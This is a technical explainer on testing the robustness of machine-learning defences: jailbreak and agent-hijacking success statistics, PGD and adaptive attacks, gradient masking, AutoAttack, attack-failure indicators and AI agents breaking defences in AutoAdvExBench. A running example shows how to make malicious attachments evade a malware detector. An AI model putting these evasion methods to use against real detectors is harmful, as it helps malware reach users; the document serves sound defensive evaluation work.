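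*The Great Pretender* (2026) also shows that a jailbreak's reported success rate can drop sharply as the evaluator requires more repeat successes. If an attack works half the time, it has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts but a 0.1% chance of succeeding all ten times. The appropriate standard depends on whether the attacker needs to get through only once or wants a dependable method.

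The formula fails if the attempts are not independent. The attachment detector gives the same file the same score every time, so sending one file 500 times is no better than sending it once. The chance of success may also differ between files. Suppose 1% of files always evade the detector after an attack and the other 99% never do. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who needs to deliver one particular file has only a 1% chance even after 500 attempts. Using an average rate in the formula overstates the benefit of repetition whenever some files are harder to get past the detector than others.

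Tests of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using other software, suggest that attacks differ widely in their chance of success. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, the US AI Safety Institute raised its average success rate from 57% to 80% by repeating its attacks several times. If every attack had had an independent 57% chance on each attempt, two attempts would have been enough to reach 82%, so some attacks must have had a much lower chance than others.

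Attempts can also depend on each other. An attacker who studies each failure may do better than the formula predicts, while one whose account the mail provider blocks after three bad attachments will do worse. In a public competition that CAISI, the institute's successor, helped to analyse, over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models, and every model failed at least once. Measuring how many files evade a detector within 10, 100 or 500 realistic attempts is safer than extrapolating from one attempt.

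### What no successes can show

If an attack fails on 300 malicious files drawn at random, its true success rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects that never appear in a trial, and call it the rule of three because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the limit for 300 files rises to about 1.5%.

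The limit applies only to that attack, with those settings, on files like those in the sample. A different attack might succeed on all 300, and 300 attempts on one file would give little evidence about other files. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical trials, raises the question of how thorough the search was whenever a trial reports no side effects, and the same question applies here.

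Even a 1% limit may not be reassuring, because an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts. To keep that overall chance below 5%, the success rate per attempt must be below about 0.01%. The tester would need around 29,000 attempts without a success to show this with 95% confidence.

When some attacks succeed, the tester can report a confidence interval for the evasion rate. If 300 of 950 files evade the detector, the 95% interval runs from about 29% to 35%. The interval accounts for chance in which files the tester drew, but not for mislabelled files or an attack that was weaker than it could have been.

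### DEEPSEC and misleading averages

DEEPSEC was a platform for comparing attacks and defences on image classifiers. Its developers presented it at a leading security conference in 2019. Carlini (2019) argued in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* that DEEPSEC's results were badly misleading, partly because of how the platform summarised them.

DEEPSEC averaged each defence's results over attacks that used different norms. By Carlini's calculation, a score of 60% would mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time if they choose a norm at random (50% L-infinity, 45% L2, 5% L0) and then choose at random among the attacks for that norm, but no real attacker would choose attacks this way.

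Averaging across attacks is misleading even within one threat model. If a detector catches 90% of malicious files under each of two attacks and 30% under a third, its average is 70%. A detector that catches 60% under all three has a lower average but is safer, because an attacker can use whichever attack works best. On one set of images, DEEPSEC reported the highest average for a defence that was less accurate than a rival under every norm, as stronger attacks had already shown.

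Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst case for each input, so that a file counts as missed if any attack succeeds on it. Suppose the attachment detector catches 950 of 1,000 malicious files when there is no attack. One attack gets 300 of those 950 past the detector and another gets 250, with 100 files in common. Together they get 450 past it, so the true positive rate under attack is 50%, not the 65% measured with the better attack alone. Carlini and colleagues say the strongest single attack often comes close to the combined figure in practice.

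DEEPSEC also generated its adversarial examples on an undefended model and then tested the defended models on them, though it described the test as white-box. This is like altering files until they evade last year's attachment detector and then sending them to this year's. If the new detector catches 80% of them, the tester has learned how well old attacks carry over, but not what an attacker could do by targeting the new detector directly. DEEPSEC concluded that all the defences were more or less effective, but according to Carlini, most of them had no robustness against the best attacks then known.

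The denominators varied as well. Against one defence, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 39% for one attack and 16.3% for another that earlier work had found to be much stronger. But it tested the defence only on examples that had fooled the undefended model. There were 134 of these out of a possible 1,000 for the first attack, and all 1,000 for the second. The 39% was therefore about 52 successes, and the 16.3% was 163.

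DEEPSEC gave no error bars, although chance made a large difference. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version of a simple one-step gradient attack 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so a single run could easily have given 25% or 40%. The code was a bigger problem than chance, and error bars would not have revealed it. Carlini's own version of the same attack succeeded 66% of the time on DEEPSEC's model.

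## Attacking the detector with full knowledge of it

The two versions of the one-step attack on DEEPSEC's model show that how a tester runs an attack can matter as much as which attack they choose. A tester who has the attachment detector's weights would normally start with projected gradient descent (PGD), whose standard form comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017).

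### Projected gradient descent

PGD repeats one small calculation many times.

1. Choose a loss that rises as the attacker gets closer to success. For a detector that flags high scores, minus the score will do.
2. Start at the original input, or at a random point within the budget.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss and move each feature a fixed distance α in the direction that raises the loss.
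4. If any feature is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then start again from another random point and keep any result that succeeds.

For an L-infinity budget, steps 3 and 4 amount to

new x = clip[ x + α × sign(gradient of the loss at x) ]

where "sign" replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, and "clip" does the projection. Other norms need a different step and a different projection.

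Suppose a toy detector has two features and two ReLUs. With r standing for a ReLU, the detector's score is

r(x₁ − x₂) + r(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.4)

and it flags anything above 0.35. A malicious file has the features (0.6, 0.2), so it scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The budget is 0.1 and the step size is 0.08.

At the start both units are on, and the gradient of the score is (1 + 2, −1 + 2) = (3, 1). Lowering both features lowers the score, so the first step moves the input to (0.52, 0.12). Both changes are within the budget and need no projection. The second unit is now off and the score is 0.4, which the detector still flags.

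With that unit off, the gradient is (1, −1), so the attacker should now raise x₂. The second step reaches (0.44, 0.20), but 0.44 is too far from 0.6, so the projection moves x₁ back to 0.5. At (0.5, 0.2) the score is 0.3, and the file evades the detector. No allowed change gives a lower score, because the score is always at least (x₁ − x₂) + (2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.4)/2 = 2x₁ − 0.7, and x₁ cannot go below 0.5.

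An attacker who spent the whole budget in the first direction would reach (0.5, 0.1), where the score is 0.4 and the attack fails. PGD succeeds because it recalculates the gradient after the unit switches off.

Deep networks are harder, because an attack can reach a point where every small step lowers the loss even though a better point exists elsewhere in the budget. According to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), the developers of PGD found that runs from many random starting points ended at similar maxima of the loss, and argued that no other attack based on gradients alone would be stronger. That argument assumes the attack has run for long enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested a group of image classifiers trained to differ from one another, whose developers had run PGD for only ten steps.

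| Cumulative changes to the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Step size three times larger | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A second attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves back towards the original | 5% |
| Several runs of the second attack on the remaining images | 0% |

Most of the apparent robustness came from the attack's settings.

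### Fooling a classifier and its guard together

Many researchers have tried adding a second model that looks for adversarial examples, on the theory that noticing an altered input is easier than labelling it correctly. They call this model a detector, but it is called a guard here to avoid confusion with the malware detector. An attachment then has to get a benign label from the malware detector and also pass the guard.

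Let s be the detector's score and g the guard's, and suppose each model flags anything above 0.5. The attacker can minimise the joint loss

max(0, s − 0.5) + max(0, g − 0.5)

which is zero only if the file passes both models. Simply minimising s + g would be a mistake. A file with scores of 0.1 and 0.7 has a lower sum than one with 0.45 and 0.45, but the guard catches the first file and neither model catches the second. The joint loss gives no credit for pushing a score further below its threshold, so it ranks the two files correctly.

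Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used objectives of this kind against ten guards from seven recent papers. They looked for the smallest successful change by minimising

(L2 distance from the original)² + c × (loss for the classifier + loss for the guard)

and searched for a suitable c. If c is too small, the label does not change, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than it needs to be. For some guards they instead treated "adversarial" as one more label, combined the two models into a single classifier and attacked that.

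They tested the guards on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. The distances in the table are average L2 changes. Without a guard, the attack needed an average change of 2.05 on digits.

| Guard | Attacker ignores the guard | Attacker targets the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" label in the classifier | Catches 98.5% on digits | Attack always succeeds on digits, at 2.26 |
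| Separate network that examines the image | 98% accurate on digits | Attack always succeeds on digits, at 2.31 |
| Separate network that examines the classifier's inner layers | Catches 81% on photographs, with 28% false positives | Fails; distance rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Check on the image's least important components | Works on digits, not on photographs | Fails if the attacker leaves those components alone |
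| Classifier that uses only the most important components | Not reported | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Series of checks on components of the inner layers | First check catches 62% on digits, with 37% false positives | Already ineffective |
| Statistical test on whole sets of images | Misses even a set of 10,000 altered photographs | Already ineffective |
| Similarity to training images with the same label | Works on digits, not on photographs | Fails on digits, at 3.81 |
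| Disagreement when parts of the network switch off at random | Catches 75% on digits and 95% on photographs | 98% of attacks succeed, at 3.68 on digits |
| Blurring the image first | Undoes 80% of the least confident attacks on digits | Fails with no increase in distance |

The original papers had mostly tested against weaker attacks. For instance, the guard on the inner layers caught 99% of simple attacks, and the first in the series of checks was reported to catch 80% with no false positives.

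The check on minor components shows how a detector can rely on a quirk of the dataset. The borders of the digit images are almost always blank, and standard attacks put faint marks there, which the check detects. An attacker who knows this can leave the borders unchanged, and the photographs have no blank borders where such marks would show.

Carlini and Wagner nearly overestimated the detector that switches off parts of the network. Their first combined objective failed because the detector's measure of disagreement varied so widely that no value of c worked, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They then dropped the combined classifier, fixed several random versions of the network and searched for a change that fooled all of them. This succeeded 98% of the time. Photographs needed a change about five times larger than without the detector, although people still could not see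 it. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

### Thirteen defences and their adaptive attacks

By 2020 most papers that proposed a defence included an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from three leading machine learning conferences, aiming to cover a range of ideas, and got past all of them. Because of how they chose the defences, the result can't be used to estimate how often published defences fail, but they did not select results for publication based on whether the attack worked. The developers of 12 defences acknowledged that the attacks were effective, and the developers of the remaining one did not reply.

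They built each attack by reading the paper and the code and asking why a standard attack might fail even if adversarial examples existed. They then changed the loss, the search method or the starting point to address that reason, and revised the attack if it still failed. The percentages in the table are accuracy under attack unless marked otherwise.

| Defence | Design | Original result | After the adaptive attack |
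|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All | Keep only the largest values in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| The Odds Are Odd | Reject images whose scores shift unusually under random noise | Detects 71.4% of attacks | Detects none |
| Generative classifiers | Judge how well each label explains the image; reject unusual results | Standard attacks ineffective | Attack always succeeds on photographs |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Compress the image first | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed | Median attack changes 14.8 pixels (15 without the defence) |
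| Rethinking softmax cross entropy | Train with a different loss | 24% under a standard attack | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Several networks jointly output a code for each label | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Train several networks to differ | 48.4% | 0% |
| EMPIR | Majority vote of networks with different numerical precision | 13.5% at a budget of 0.1 | 1.5% at a budget of 0.031 |
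| Temporal dependency | Compare the transcript of part of a recording with the whole | Some attacks fail however large the change | Attack always succeeds; median change 46 (41 without the defence) |
| Mixup inference | Blend the image with others and average the outputs | About 57% | 43.9% (42.5% without the defence) |
| ME-Net | Delete random pixels and reconstruct the image | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | One guard per label, trained on attacked images | 30% and 55% in two versions | 11% and 37% |
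| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Reject images that noise changes too easily or that take too many steps to attack | Attack succeeds 8.5% or 32% of the time, depending on the loss | Attack often passes both checks |

Several of the original tests used the wrong loss. *The Odds Are Odd* relied on two peculiarities of standard attacks. PGD makes the classifier unusually confident, while attacks that look for the smallest change leave the image so close to the boundary between labels that noise moves it back across. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until the classifier's scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The defence caught 17% of these images, and it caught none when the attack also averaged over the noise.

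The mistake in a developer's own attack could be subtle, as it was for asymmetrical adversarial training, which uses a separate detector for each label to check whether an image belongs there. The developers' attack first fooled the classifier, then tried to raise the score of the most confident detector for any wrong label, even though the image only had to pass the detector for the label the classifier had chosen. Targeting one wrong label at a time corrected this and reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%. The researchers had at first expected the defence to withstand their attacks because its developers seemed to have tested it properly.

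Other tests used an unsuitable search method. In k-Winners Take All, tiny changes to the image made the scores jump, so each gradient was valid only over a very short distance (a form of gradient masking, covered in the next section). Averaging the gradient over 20,000 random nearby points gave the attack a reliable direction. Randomness caused similar trouble in mixup inference. Its developers had averaged the results of several failed attacks, but averaging the gradient at each step worked much better.

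The evaluation of the sparse Fourier defence contained a more basic error. The attack targeted the undefended classifier, and the altered images were then passed through the defence, so the attack took no account of the defence.

Training on a weak attack can also make a model less robust. Adversarial training means attacking the training data and teaching the model to label the results correctly. ME-Net combined with adversarial training kept only 32% accuracy under attack, while the same network with adversarial training alone kept over 40%.

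Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques and found that their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences. A later section describes a similar exercise from 2025 on 12 defences for language models.

### Why strong claims for a guard are suspect

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a short proof that offers a way to check a claim about a detector before anyone attacks it. Suppose a classifier with a detector labels an original image correctly and, for every change up to ε, either rejects the altered image or labels it correctly. Then someone can use it to build a classifier that never rejects anything and labels the image correctly after any change up to ε/2.

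The new classifier takes an image that an attacker may have altered by up to ε/2 and runs the guarded classifier on it. If the guarded classifier accepts the image, the new classifier outputs its label. Otherwise, it searches all images within ε/2 of the altered one for an image that the guarded classifier accepts, and outputs the guarded classifier's label for that image. The search must succeed, because the original image is within range and the guarded classifier accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. The guarded classifier never accepts and mislabels an image within that distance, so the new classifier's answer is correct.

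The proof assumes unlimited computing time for the search, which is impractical for a deep network, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that the best robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power, so even a slow classifier with a very high score would be a breakthrough. He admits that nobody knows this for certain.

He applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any then known. The developers of one detector reported results implying 75% accuracy against L2 changes of up to 2.9. The proof implies that a classifier could then reach 75% accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, where the best known figure was 30%. Either the developers had made a major unnoticed discovery, or their attack was too weak. In another case, the allowed change was larger than the average distance between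 a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have turned one into the other.

A claim can pass this check and still be false. The figures for The Odds Are Odd implied 66% accuracy at half the budget, which was plausible because a known classifier achieved 79%. But Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the method's detection rate to zero.

The proof also needs a measure of distance in which two changes made in succession move an input no farther than the sum of their sizes. The attachment detector's threat model has no such measure, since it allows any change that keeps the malicious code running. But if the mail system blocks every file that either the detector or a guard flags, the two form one larger detector. The tester should then attack that combination, and its false positives should include the benign files that the guard flags.

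### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Because so many developers had tested their own defences with weak attacks, researchers wanted a test that worked the same way for everyone. AutoAttack, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE, a version of PGD that needs no manual tuning and uses the standard classification loss;
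- APGD-DLR, the same method with a loss based on differences between the scores for each label;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error;
- Square Attack, which searches at random and needs no gradients.

An image counts as an error if any of the four attacks succeeds. Using different attacks helps because some of them fail badly on certain models.

*RobustBench* (2020) built a public leaderboard around this test, which now covers more than 120 models. It excludes models that have zero gradients, make random choices or solve an optimisation problem for each input, unless the defence has provable guarantees. These features often hinder gradient attacks without making a model more robust.

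The best-known ranking, on RobustBench, uses CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which lets an attack change each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raised the record for accuracy under attack from about 71% to 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used robustness benchmark. It finds that recent robust models have come closer to the accuracy of ordinary models on unaltered images, but a substantial gap remains.

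A fixed test works best on models without unusual defences. On such models, Bartoldson and colleagues note, a 40-step PGD attack leaves accuracy only about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does. Several of the 13 defences above depended on random choices, so RobustBench's rules would have excluded them from its leaderboard, and attacking others required a loss written specially for them. Developers can also tune a defence, deliberately or not, to the four attacks they know it will face. RobustBench therefore invites adaptive attacks, especially when AutoAttack's warnings suggest that a score is too high. The leaderboard lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced alongside AutoAttack's figure.

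*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automates the choice of which attacks to combine. This adds some flexibility and saves manual work, but a program that selects from existing attacks will not identify when a defence needs a new loss.

### When the label is no longer right

A score of 73.71% leaves less than 26 points for improvement, because some of the altered images no longer show what their labels say. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model got 2,629 of the 10,000 test images wrong under AutoAttack. The researchers showed the altered versions of those images to three people and to GPT-4, a language model that can also interpret images. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

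By this standard 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the model. In the others, no object was clearly recognisable. Assuming people would label the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test would be about 90%. The researchers had separately predicted that models would level off at around the same figure, based on how robustness grew with model size and training data.

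Without the invalid images, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%. The model still got 1,902 valid images wrong, so bad labels explain only about a quarter of its errors. The estimate is rough because all three people belonged to the research team, and the attack had targeted the model rather than them. Even so, the results mean that 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark, and that small differences between future models scoring near 90% may be weak evidence about robustness.

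A tester would make a similar mistake with the attachment detector by counting a file as a successful evasion even though the changes to it had stopped its malicious code from running.

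## Checking that the attack was a fair test

A tester can also make the opposite mistake and judge the detector robust when the attack has gone wrong. One common cause is gradient masking, a property of a model that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist.

Suppose the attachment detector rounds every feature to the nearest tenth before it computes a score. Changing a feature from 0.62 to 0.63 has no effect, because both values round to 0.6. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so PGD's steps don't change the features. But lowering the same feature to 0.5 might still get the file past the detector, and PGD would not find that change.

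### Three forms of gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They distinguished three forms:

- Shattered gradients don't exist or are wrong, because the model contains a step such as rounding or because of numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run, because the defence makes random choices. The gradient for one set of choices may be useless for the next.
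- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a network many times in succession, feeding each output into the next run. The overall gradient is a product with one factor per run. Fifty factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty factors of 2 to about 10¹⁵.

An attacker can usually recover a usable gradient. If one step of the defence has no gradient, the attacker runs the real defence to get the score but substitutes a smooth approximation of that step when calculating the gradient. In the rounding example, they can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough over the many iterations of an attack. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If it involves a long chain of computation, they can use an approximation here too, or rewrite the problem in variables that avoid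 the chain.

Athalye and colleagues tried this on nine defences from a leading machine learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks got past six of these completely and one partly, within the threat model that each paper had stated. For four of them, the reported and corrected accuracies under attack were:

| Defence | Form of masking | Reported | Corrected |
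|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding: turn each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations: compress, crop or rebuild the image first | Shattered, sometimes also stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend: replace the image with a more probable one nearby | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

Accuracy also fell to 0% for a defence that switches off units at random. Its developers had tested it only with a one-step attack. For random resizing, the developers had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy. Defense-GAN replaces each image with a similar one from an image generator.

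The two defences that did not mask their gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what was claimed. One kept 47% accuracy at the perturbation budget used for most of the other defences.

Gradient masking still misleads researchers. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review and testing tool by an independent researcher, cites two findings from 2025. One is that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some settings. The other is that defences that clean up an image with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, are far less robust once the attacker calculates the gradient correctly and samples the randomness properly.

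### Five warning signs

A tester can often spot masking in ordinary results. The first four signs below come from Athalye and colleagues, and the last comes from Carlini and colleagues.

1. A one-step attack beats an iterative one. An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
2. A black-box attack beats a white-box one. The white-box attacker could have run the same black-box attack, so the extra information must be leading them astray.
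3. Success does not approach 100% as the budget grows. With no limit, the attacker could replace the input with one that the model labels differently, so any remaining failures are the attack's fault.
4. Random noise finds errors that the attack misses. Random search is normally far less efficient than following the gradient. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per input.
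5. More steps still improve the result. The attack has not finished, and the reported robustness partly reflects when the tester stopped it. Doubling the number of steps should make no difference.

The developers' own results for thermometer encoding already showed the second sign. When they combined the encoding with adversarial training, accuracy was 80% under their white-box attack but 67% on images altered to fool a different network. The corrected white-box attack reduced accuracy to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

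Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks input by input, since a white-box attack might succeed on more files overall and still fail on a hundred that a black-box attack gets past the detector.

The third sign is harder to interpret for malware. If the malicious code must still run, some files may have no version that the detector would label benign, so even a perfect attack would fall short of 100% success. The tester can avoid this problem by changing the feature values directly for this one check, without requiring a working file.

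### Diagnosing a table of results

Suppose a tester does this with the attachment detector. Its features all run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 1 imposes no limit. The invented results below show how many of the 950 flagged files get past the detector. PGD starts from each file's original features.

| Attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 95 | 140 | 160 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 133 | 190 | 361 |
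| PGD, 100 steps | 133 | 190 | 361 |
| Changes designed to fool a different model | 228 | 399 | 817 |
| 10,000 random changes per file | 4 | 11 | Not run |

PGD beats the one-step attack at every budget, and doubling the number of steps doesn't change the results. PGD also succeeds on every file that random noise gets through. But the attack designed for a different model, which uses no information about this one, does much better than PGD. And with no limit on the budget, PGD gets only 361 of the 950 files through, although copying the features of any attachment that the detector labels benign would get all of them through.

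Extra steps don't help, so the attack is not stopping too early. The tester looks at the 589 files that survived the unlimited attack and finds that PGD never changed them, because every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. The cause is the detector's last calculation, a sigmoid that turns a raw score into a probability p between 0 and 1. A raw score of 20 gives a probability about two billionths below 1, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so the computed slope is zero.

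The fix is to attack the raw score, since lowering it also lowers the probability. Suppose that, with a budget of 0.1, PGD then makes the detector miss 437 of the 950 malicious files it originally caught, and with no limit, all 950. The corrected attack gives a true positive rate of 51.3% at a budget of 0.1, measured over all 1,000 malicious files, compared with 81.7% under the first attack.

### Six indicators of attack failure

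This kind of diagnosis takes experience. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six measurements that software can make automatically and pairs each with a fix.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or the computer cannot calculate it | Approximate the step that causes the problem |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies widely among almost identical inputs | Average over the randomness or over nearby inputs |
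| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later, unsuccessful input | Keep the best input found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving at the end | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the stand-in model that the tester attacked, but not the real defence | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

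Two of these need a threshold. To measure instability, the software calculates the loss L₀ at the input and the losses L₁ to L₁₀₀ at 100 random points very close to it, then computes

average of |Lᵢ − L₀| / |L₀|, capped at 1

and reports a problem at 0.1 or above. The two models with noisy gradients averaged about 0.4 and 1, while the others were close to zero, so the exact threshold hardly mattered. For incomplete optimisation, the measure is

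improvement in the best loss over the last 10 steps / improvement over the whole run

and the threshold is 1%.

To save work, the tester first checks about ten inputs for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions, because either would make a full attack pointless. After the attack, they check for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, apply the fixes and repeat the attack on the affected inputs. If the attack still fails and no indicator explains why, they try one with no limit.

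Pintor and colleagues applied this to seven published defences, using 100 images for each. The percentages are accuracy under attack.

| Defence | Main faults in the original attack | Original | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners Take All | Unstable predictions, silent success | 67% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, too few steps | 32% | 0% |
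| Ensemble diversity | Too few steps | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one of its checks) | Incomplete optimisation | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | Incomplete optimisation, wrong loss | 75% | 3% |

Defensive distillation had the same fault as the invented attachment detector. Its final calculation saturated, and attacking the raw scores solved the problem. Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences because others had already shown that the original tests were wrong, so the results show that the indicators can find known faults. Deep Neural Rejection is stronger evidence, since nobody had broken it before. As a control, Pintor and colleagues ran a sound attack on an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. It triggered no indicators, and accuracy was 0% for the undefended network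 and 48% for the adversarially trained one.

Silent success is a programming error, and Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. Any defence tested with that code may therefore have a score that is too high.

They also repeated a published attack on MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware. Of 100 programs that MalConv had flagged, it still detected 26 after the attack. But the gradient was unavailable for some inputs, again because of a sigmoid at the output. For 12% of the programs, the attack also found an evading version and then discarded it. Keeping those versions would presumably reduce the 26 to about 14. An attack on a linear Android malware detector, whose gradient is constant, triggered no indicators.

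The indicators were less conclusive for six other image classifiers, most of them from RobustBench. The unlimited attack failed on at least two of the ten inputs tested for each classifier, and Pintor and colleagues judged the robustness claims unreliable. I think that goes slightly too far. An attack can search poorly far from the original input but still search well within a small perturbation budget, so the failure is a reason to try a better attack but not yet evidence that the scores are wrong.

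A clean result does not prove robustness either. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bug but cannot show that none remain. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that researchers had begun to treat five signs of masking as a sufficient test, although the signs do not cover every case. Carlini and colleagues had already described their own, longer checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient". The last two fixes in the table of indicators also require someone who understands the defence well enough to design a new loss.

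### Planting examples for the attack to find

The signs and indicators all depend on something visibly going wrong. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed testing the attack on a problem with a known answer. They alter the defended model so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the budget, then run the original attack and count how often it finds one.

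For each image, the procedure is as follows.

1. Generate some random variations well inside the budget and others exactly at its limit.
2. Keep every layer of the network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer to give the original image and the inner variations one label and the outer variations another.
4. Check that it separates them perfectly. Each outer variation is then an adversarial example for the original image.
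5. Run the attack on the new model.

The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. The tester also tries random search with a similar number of attempts. If random search does nearly as well as the attack, the planted examples were too easy to find.

A guard that rejects suspicious inputs needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the guard must accept the planted examples. An attack that doesn't account for the guard might still pass this version, because the guard may reject very few inputs on this artificial task. The inverted version therefore plants examples that the guard rejects, and the attack has to find one of them.

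Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences whose original evaluations were too weak, and it flagged 11 of them. Two of the 13 had not been broken before. For the first, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time, because the developers had left part of the network in a state that changed the network's behaviour during the attack. Correcting this and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 75 raised that rate to 100% and cut the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. The second defence used a guard model, which the original attack did not take into account. That attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack aimed at both models scored 99% and cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

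An evaluation can pass this test and still be weak, as two did. In one, the attack worked properly, but the developers had set it to move each image away from the label the classifier predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test could not reveal this problem because its artificial classifier is never wrong about the original image. For the other defence, the test was too easy. Random search found the planted examples more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

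An attack that finds planted examples in a model with a new last layer may still miss the natural ones in the original model. If an attack misses the planted examples, that does not prove that the defence is weak, but it does mean that the attack's failure against the original model is no evidence of robustness.

All 13 evaluations were weak, so 11 out of 13 measures how often the test catches a bad evaluation, not how often it wrongly rejects a good one. The closest evidence on false alarms comes from the improved attacks on the same defences. Nine passed the test, and four failed even though they had greatly reduced the accuracy of the defences they targeted. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that those four could be made stronger still, in which case the test was right to fail them.

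### Automating the evaluator's work

Much of this work still requires someone to read the defence's code and work out how to attack it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do the whole job. It gave AI agents the code of a defended image classifier, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images to alter. An agent succeeded if it reduced the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

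The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from published research and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course, whose writers made the code as easy to analyse as possible. Research code is much messier. The researchers found 211 papers with suitable defences and public code, but could get the code working for only 46 of them.

The table combines results from the first version of the paper and *AutoAdvExBench* as published at a conference later in 2025.

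| Agent | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 look almost equal on the simplified code, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. Someone who tested only on the simplified code would have missed most of the difference.

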